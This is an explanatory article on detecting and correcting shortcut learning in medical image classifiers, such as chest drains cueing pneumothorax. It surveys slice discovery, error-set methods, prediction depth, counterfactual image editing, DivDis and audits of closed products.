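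*Slicing Through Bias* also reports a less familiar possible shortcut, the cables of a heart monitor. Among patients with atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the cables appeared in 99% of the labelled images in the best slice and 50% in the worst. The classifier may use the cables as a cue for atelectasis, or patients with cables may be sicker and show clearer signs of it. Counting how many patients without atelectasis have cables, and comparing the classifier's scores for those with and without them, would help to distinguish these explanations.

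*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested slice discovery on known shortcuts. The researchers added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to CheXpert images and trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart in them. Each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the positive images and on 40%, 30% or 20% of the negative ones, respectively, so the training data contained many counterexamples, both positive images without the mark and negative images with it. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unknown one.

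Their method, a version of a program called DOMINO, sorts the images into 15 groups with similar classifier predictions and similar features from CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and captions. Comparing images with and without the lines missed the larger gap that the tag caused. The groups revealed that gap without any labels for either mark. One group matched neither mark, presumably because the underlying X-rays differed in other ways.

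Bissoto and colleagues consistently found groups of unaltered X-rays where accuracy was below 60%, although it was around 90% in most groups. Splitting the images by any of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, did not produce a group with accuracy that low. The groups averaged about 1,500 of the 22,281 test images, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A more serious concern is that the program sorts images partly by the classifier's prediction, so it can group images whose predictions are uncertain. If a classifier with accurate probabilities gives a group of images scores of about 0.55, it will be right on about 55% of them whether or not it uses a shortcut. In a skin-image collection, the same method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%, so at least 684 of the benign lesions must have been false alarms. These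 images may share a misleading feature, or they may be mostly false alarms that the program grouped by their high scores. The skin groups did match visible traits such as colour and size, but the X-ray groups matched none of the recorded attributes well. The study gives no cause for the X-ray groups' low accuracy, so somebody would have to look at the images to find one.

### Searching without the network's features, or without metadata

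Clustering a network's features can miss a problem that those features don't capture. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu point out in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, so an image flaw that causes errors may barely affect the features. This applies less to shortcuts, since a network can't rely on a cue that it has discarded.

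Their method groups images using only the pictures themselves. A Fourier transform splits each image into broad and fine patterns of light and dark. The program averages the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness to make a profile, then groups images with similarly shaped profiles. Blurring or noise changes the profile even when a person sees little difference. The researchers trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on three other collections. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, the AUC on NIH images was 0.645 in the worst of the method's groups, while groups based on age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam all scored between 0.824 and 0.863.

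The worst group appears to be the "outliers", since its AUC matches the one reported for them. Halimi and colleagues formed the outliers by pooling all the clusters with fewer than ten images. These images differ from the rest, but not necessarily in the same way, so they may share no single cue. The outliers scored below the full test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and collection and above it in the other two. On held-out CheXpert images, their scores did not stand out. That pattern fits networks performing worse on unfamiliar images better than it fits a shortcut learned in training. The researchers found no visible or demographic difference that readily explained the pattern.

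*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, where developers know which attributes matter but their records don't include them. Its system, CAPRA, predicts attributes such as age band or image quality from the image, corrects those predictions using a small set of images with real metadata, and compares a classifier's performance across the predicted groups. The groups matched the attribute most closely tied to failure for 83.3% of retinal photographs (age), 81.7% of skin images (position on the body) and 70.5% of CheXpert X-rays (direction of the beam). On the X-rays, simply clustering the images did slightly better, at 72.2%.

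People must choose the attributes CAPRA predicts, so it would not have discovered chest drains unless someone had already listed them. Li and colleagues also caution that the predicted attributes are not ground truth. Once a cue has been named, CAPRA is useful for extending a few hundred labels to a whole archive, with the same risks as the drain detectors.

### Collecting what an early network gets wrong

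Errors on the training images could help a developer find counterexamples in the data the network learned from, but a fully trained network may have memorised them and make no errors there at all. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by stopping early. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited time.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set.
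3. Make extra copies of those images in the training data.
4. Train a second network on the enlarged data.

The method relies on the easy rule being learned first. After a short time, the network should handle waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and still fail on waterbirds on land. The error set for the Waterbirds benchmark did contain 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 49 images. But these were only 19.1% of the error set. The published figures imply roughly the following composition:

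| | Share of training images | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 52% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 2% |

About half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassifies them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so early in training it favours the more common class. Someone who looked through the error set without a comparison might conclude that the network is bad at waterbirds and overlook the background.

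CelebA shows why it matters to compare errors with correct answers. The error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. Blond women made up about three-quarters, so a reader who looked only at the errors would mostly see women. Among blond people, men were about 11% of those the early network got wrong and fewer than 1% of those it got right. A reader could notice that difference by comparing 100 blond people from each group.

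The search also depends on how long the first network trains. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains that the error set approaches the whole training set with too little training and an empty set with too much. On Waterbirds, the second network did best when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data.

Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings using validation images labelled for the cue. With those labels, accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% under standard training to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, it fell below standard training, to 62.5% and 40.6%. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but someone has to know the cue to label them. The method can spare a developer from labelling the whole training set, and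 its error set can suggest a cue, but its published accuracy doesn't apply to a cue that nobody has named.

Copying the error set is also risky when labels are wrong. In the example of 10,000 images, giving the 350 errors extra weight would teach the second network 270 wrong answers along with 80 useful ones.

### Features learned too early

Researchers can also find signs of a shortcut before examining any of a network's errors. Murali and colleagues measured prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to reach its answer. At each layer, a program finds the 29 training images whose internal features are most similar to those of the image being tested and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the result of the vote no longer changes. A low depth means that a simple feature was enough to classify the image.

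The argument is that a network shouldn't be able to settle a difficult diagnosis in its early layers. In a 121-layer network trained to find pneumothorax in NIH X-rays, many images had a depth of only 4 or 40. These two peaks in the distribution of depths appeared after one pass through the training data and hardly changed afterwards. Heat maps for the early layers highlighted chest drains and irrelevant marks. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.74 for those without.

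The researchers also compared two sets of NIH images with the same healthy patients. The average depth was 53 when every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75 when none did. Networks trained on diseased and healthy X-rays from different sources, including the early COVID-19 combination, had a large peak within the first four layers.

The method looks for unusually easy predictions because networks are most likely to use simple cues. Murali and colleagues showed this with artificial images that had a coat or a dress at the bottom, which was the class to predict, and a second picture on top that always matched the class. When the top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, the network relied on it and scored 50.75%, about chance, once the researchers blanked it out. When the top picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, the network scored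 98.95% without it. The network had ignored the photograph even though it was perfectly correlated with the class.

Low depth suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a completely collapsed lung may also be easy to recognise. The method can also miss a shortcut, since a cue as complex as the disease itself may produce no early peak. A person still has to decide how hard the task ought to be and then recognise what the heat map is highlighting. In the pneumothorax study, the researchers already knew about drains, but a faint change in contrast across the whole picture would be much harder to name.

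### When the counterexamples share something else

After someone has named a cue, the counterexamples themselves need a closer look, because a network may be able to explain them away. A study of text shows this clearly, since a program can detect a cue in sentences without the errors of a drain detector. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. They suspected that the classifiers used shortcuts based on shared words, and counted the training examples for and against three such rules in MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs:

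| Rule: the first sentence implies the second if the second | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit within the first | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Every contradicting pair shows the cue without the class, because the words overlap but the implication fails. The word-overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other 261 are counterexamples.

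But in 133 of these, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can fit these pairs, about half of the counterexamples, and still keep the shortcut if it learns that overlapping words mean the first sentence implies the second unless only the first contains a negation. That leaves 128 counterexamples, and the amended rule is right for 94% of the remaining pairs.

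To test for this, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which contradicted the rules. Four classifiers were almost always right on the pairs that fit the rules, but most of their scores were below 10% on the pairs that contradicted them. BERT, the strongest of the four at the time, scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

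Adding 30,000 similar pairs, which enlarged the training data by about 8%, solved most of the problem on the test. The improvement partly carried over to sentence types that the researchers had left out of the additions, but not always. When the additions included passive sentences only where the implication failed, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where the implication held. It had probably learned another exception, that a passive first sentence never implies the second.

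Chest drains could produce the same pattern. Many drained patients without a pneumothorax may have visible fluid in the chest, which is why they were given a drain. A network could learn that a drain means pneumothorax unless there is fluid. That rule would fit all those counterexamples but still raise a false alarm for a patient whose pneumothorax has healed with the drain still in place. To check for this, a developer would have to split the drained patients without a pneumothorax by whether they have visible fluid, then count and test each group separately.

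## What to do when there are no counterexamples

Splitting counterexamples into finer groups often produces an empty group. Sometimes a whole cell of the table is empty, as with malignant lesions beside a coloured patch in ISIC. In the early COVID-19 collections, both conflicting cells are empty. A hospital that buys a commercial product usually can't see the table. Reanalysing the training data doesn't help with an empty cell, because some shortcut fits every label as well as the intended rule does, so the missing evidence has to come from outside that data.

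### Collecting the missing cases

Real images of the missing kind are the most convincing evidence, and it is easy to estimate how many images must be searched to find them. If they make up a share *p* of an archive, finding 20 means looking at about 20/*p* images, or 4,000 at 0.5%. Twenty is enough to reveal a gap as large as CheXNet's for undrained patients. However, 4,000 images have only a 53% probability of containing at least 20. Raising that to 95% takes about 5,600 images, or more than 90 hours of reading at a minute each.

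A cheap cue detector cuts the reading. Suppose the archive already has reliable diagnoses and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, as in the earlier example. Among patients without a pneumothorax, a person reads only the images flagged for a drain. Among patients with one, they read only the unflagged images. If 0.5% of each group conflicts with the shortcut, finding 20 conflicting images takes on average:

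| Missing case | Images for the detector | Images for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Drain without pneumothorax | 4,700 | 250 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 4,200 | 650 |

Most of the 250 are false alarms, so a more specific detector would shorten the first search. In nearly all of the 650 images, the detector missed a drain, so the second search needs a more sensitive detector.

The first search also misses 15% of the patients with drains, probably those whose drains are faintest. The resulting test set contains mostly conspicuous drains, so a classifier that relies on drains may do worse on it than on patients with drains in general.

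When *p* is zero, searching for counterexamples is useless, so the developer has to work out where in ordinary care they would arise. Undrained pneumothoraces, for example, would appear on the first X-rays taken in an emergency department. A skin clinic could place a ruler beside every second mole for a few months, whatever the doctor suspects, to break the link between rulers and suspicion.

Developers with a limited labelling budget often choose the images on which the classifier is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy example to argue that this fails when the classifier has learned a shortcut, because it is then confidently wrong on images where the cue and the true label conflict. For example, an X-ray of a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax might get a pneumothorax score of 0.97 and never be chosen for labelling. It is safer to choose images by whether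 they contain the cue, or at random.

### Taking both classes from the same source

When the cue is the hospital, the remedy is to select images so that the ratio of positives to negatives is the same at every hospital. The hospitals can contribute different numbers of images. For example, if one has 300 positives and another has 100, taking three negatives per positive from each makes 25% of the images from both hospitals positive, so the hospital alone no longer predicts the class.

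Matching excludes any hospital with no positives, however many negatives it has. It would have required the developers of the COVID-19 classifiers to discard the whole NIH archive, which probably explains why matching was unattractive when data were scarce.

Matching removes only the differences that the developer matches on. If a hospital X-rays its COVID-19 patients in bed and everyone else standing up, the patient's position still predicts the diagnosis unless the developer matches on position too. Matching also changes how common the disease is in the data, so the developer should set the classifier's threshold using ordinary, unmatched patients.

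### Testing where cue and class separate

As with the coloured patches, testing at a new site adds information only if that site has images in the cell that is empty in the training data, so researchers should count those images before running the test.

The result also needs to be split by whether the images conflict with the shortcut, because overall accuracy can hide a failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images at the new site conflict with the shortcut, and a classifier is right on 40% of those and 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 89.4%, which looks like an ordinary small drop for a new hospital. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can distort whole benchmarks. Pooling different kinds of new images can produce a pattern in which, across many models, those with higher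 accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on new data. Researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

A developer can also add new sites to the training data. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), even unlimited data may not be enough to separate the cue from the class if the cue relates to the class in the same way at every site. In one of the paper's settings, the amount of data needed grows with 1/*γ*², where *γ* measures how much the sites differ, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed. A few very different hospitals can therefore help more than many similar ones.

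### Adding and removing the cue

A developer can create the missing counterexamples by adding the cue to test images or removing it, as the scale-bar study did with digital rulers. Each edited image is compared with its original, so differences between patients can't explain a change in the score. However, the classifier could be responding to traces of the edit rather than to the cue.

The crudest edit is to black out the cue, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the black pixels can bias the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which blanking out parts of a picture changed the label given by a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from flatworm to "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle". This happened whether the missing parts were important, unimportant or random. A vision transformer, a newer type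 of network, still gave the same label or a reasonable one. Anyone who blacks out a drain should therefore also black out areas of the same size elsewhere, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as hospital markers.

Weng and colleagues measured how large such traces can be. They trained classifiers for pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and skin cancer on data in which either half or all of the positives showed a cue. In the first case the data were balanced, so the cue was useless for predicting the class. Their image generator then added or removed the cue in each test image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed on average by:

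| Cue | Balanced training: size of change | Cue on all positives: size of change | Same classifier, cue added | Same classifier, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.13 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.36 | +0.26 | −0.40 |
| Ruler | 0.09 | 0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 |

A change of 0.12 after a pacemaker edit would not be evidence of a shortcut, since the classifier with balanced training changed that much too. Its changes went in both directions and averaged within 0.02 of zero, so the direction of a change is more informative than its size.

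The drain results are a reason to test both directions. The classifier trained on data where every positive had a drain clearly depended on drains, because its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced test data. Yet removing drains lowered its scores by only 0.04, perhaps because the generator left part of the tube behind. A separate classifier guides the edit, and Weng and colleagues report that most failed edits happen because the guidance stops as soon as that classifier's prediction changes.

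Developers can train a classifier on balanced data for comparison. Outsiders can't, but they can pass images through the editor without requesting a change and see how far the classifier's scores move. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses a related control to separate the effects of two steps in its editor, and has people assess the images without knowing how each was made.

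### Generated images of the missing case

An image generator can also change the disease and leave the cue in place. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax from X-rays but kept the drain, which produced images with the cue but not the disease. The classifier they tested gave false positives on these images. A COVID-19 classifier also gave false positives when they removed the signs of COVID-19 but kept the hospital's markings.

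Generators learn from the same archives as classifiers, where drains and pneumothoraces occur together, so a generator prompted to remove the disease may also remove the drain. RadEdit prevents this with two outlines. A diffusion model adds noise to a picture and then removes it step by step, guided by a text description. RadEdit applies the description only inside an "edit" outline, restores the original picture inside a "keep" outline after every step, and lets the rest adjust so that no seam appears. The method assumes that the disease and the cue (here, the drain) mostly occupy different parts of the image. But a drain often lies in the same space as the trapped air, so the "keep" outline could preserve some signs of the pneumothorax, and a classifier that still detected one would be partly right.

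Without such outlines, unrequested changes are common. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding at a time to normal X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 of the edited images and judged 93% realistic, though the study included no real X-rays for comparison. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of the images, depending on the finding requested, but in 92% when that finding was fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart trouble.

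The team then tested four existing X-ray models. Editing an image to add one finding changed the scores for all the others, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a shortcut. But a higher score for an enlarged heart may often have been correct. Two of the models also tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited images, whatever edit had been requested, possibly because they were responding to the editing itself. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited images may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

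*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing on edited images can be useful despite these problems. The team trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lung, each on data with a stronger artificial link than the last between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam. The AUC on real test images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it did little to reveal the shortcut. When a generator changed the apparent direction of the beam, 11% of predictions flipped for the classifier trained without the link, and 47% for the one trained with the strongest link.

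Some of those flips may have been justified. When the researchers checked the generator, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 72.6% of the images with a changed view. The rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence than either figure alone, because it compares classifiers under the same kind of edit. The generator was less reliable for medical devices such as tubes, where the checking classifier found the requested state (device or no device) in 72.9% of cases.

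Researchers can also add generated images to the training data. When the link was strongest, Xing and colleagues cut the share of flipped predictions from 59.3% to 11.5% by adding them. Copying the rare real combinations did not keep that share near its level without a link. Cooke and colleagues also trained on edited X-rays, and their model's AUCs rose by 3–19% on held-out images. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the retrained model learned a slight reverse shortcut, underpredicting a disease when another was present.

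A generator can't learn what an untreated pneumothorax looks like if every pneumothorax in its training images appears with a drain. The information needed to separate the two has to come from other archives, as in Xing and colleagues' pretraining on CheXpert, or from a person who draws the outlines. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids a separate generator by copying the evidence that a classifier uses in positive images into other images. If the copied piece were a drain, a reader would see the shortcut, but the method couldn't supply the missing signs of disease.

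### Training classifiers to disagree

A developer may have plenty of new images but no labels for them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* uses such images to train two classifiers that both fit the labelled data but follow different rules. In the cow example, one might learn the animal and the other the grass. The method, DivDis, computes one set of features for each image and passes it to two small classifiers, called heads. Training minimises:

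total error = errors on labelled images + *λ*₁ × dependence between the heads + *λ*₂ × deviation from the expected class shares

The program calculates the last two terms on the unlabelled images. Dependence is zero when one head's answers give no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that still relied on the grass could disagree with the other on every image by giving the opposite answer. The last term stops a head from giving every image the same answer.

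Someone then has to choose between the heads. By default, a person labels the 16 unlabelled images on which the heads differ most and picks the more accurate head. Alternatively, they can compare heat maps and pick the head whose map highlights the animal.

Lee and colleagues removed every Waterbirds training image in which the background didn't match the bird. Standard training then reached 7.0% accuracy on the worst group, while DivDis, which also uses unlabelled images, reached 82.4%. DivDis depends on the unlabelled images including birds on mismatched backgrounds, as they did here. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) also assumes, for a related method, that the unlabelled data include counterexamples to the cue.

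In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the cue matched the class in the unlabelled images. On pictures that each joined a digit and a vehicle, DivDis worked best when the cue matched the class in half of the unlabelled images. A related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which pushes the classifiers to differ on every unlabelled image, worked best when the cue was always wrong. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods should perform at chance if the cue always matches the class in the unlabelled images too. Using the second-best type of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers didn't help.

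Hospital archives are unlikely to have the mixture of images that suited DivDis best, in which the shortcut is right half the time. In the Munich test images, a rule based only on the drain would be right for 85% of patients. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, instead train for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled images.

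The results on real medical images are modest where the cue is a drain. On NIH-CXR14, Lee and colleagues report these AUCs:

| | Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| DivDis | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis closed only about a tenth of the gap. The researchers had also selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required already knowing the cue and being able to identify it. The training data weren't short of counterexamples, so the experiment doesn't show how DivDis would perform on an X-ray collection that had none.

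DivDis did better on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset that tests tumour recognition at a hospital absent from the labelled data. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that also used unlabelled images. For this task the developer needed only unlabelled images from other hospitals, which are much easier to get than images sorted by a cue nobody has named.

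### Testing a closed product

A hospital that can submit images to a product and read its answers can run most of these tests without seeing the training data. It can first fill the four cells from its own archive. Treatment records show when doctors inserted and removed each drain, so the hospital can use them to find images with and without drains with little effort, although someone should still check the selected images. If the product returns scores, 25 images per cell are enough to reveal heavy reliance on a drain, as in Kina and Petersen's test.

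Many products return only a yes or no, so the test needs more images. With 100 drained and 100 undrained patients, none of whom has a pneumothorax, false-alarm rates of 30% and 10% would differ by more than three standard errors. The hospital should run this test at the threshold its doctors will use.

A test needs fewer images if they are paired. A clinic can photograph the same mole with and without a ruler. A hospital may have X-rays of a patient's re-expanded lung from just before and just after a drain came out. If the ruler or drain had no effect on the classifier, its answers should change in either direction about equally often. Six changes, all in the same direction, would then have a probability of only about 3%. The hospital should recheck the X-rays to make sure the lung didn't collapse again between them.

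Edited images also let the hospital test cases that its archive lacks. Weng and colleagues' test needs no diagnoses, because it measures only how the scores change. If a product reports pneumothorax more often after someone edits a drain into the images, but not after a control edit of the same size, the hospital has good evidence that the product responds to drains. This doesn't show whether the training data contained counterexamples, which only the company can count. If the test finds no shortcut, that result applies only to the cues and product version tested, so the hospital should keep the images and repeat the test after every update.
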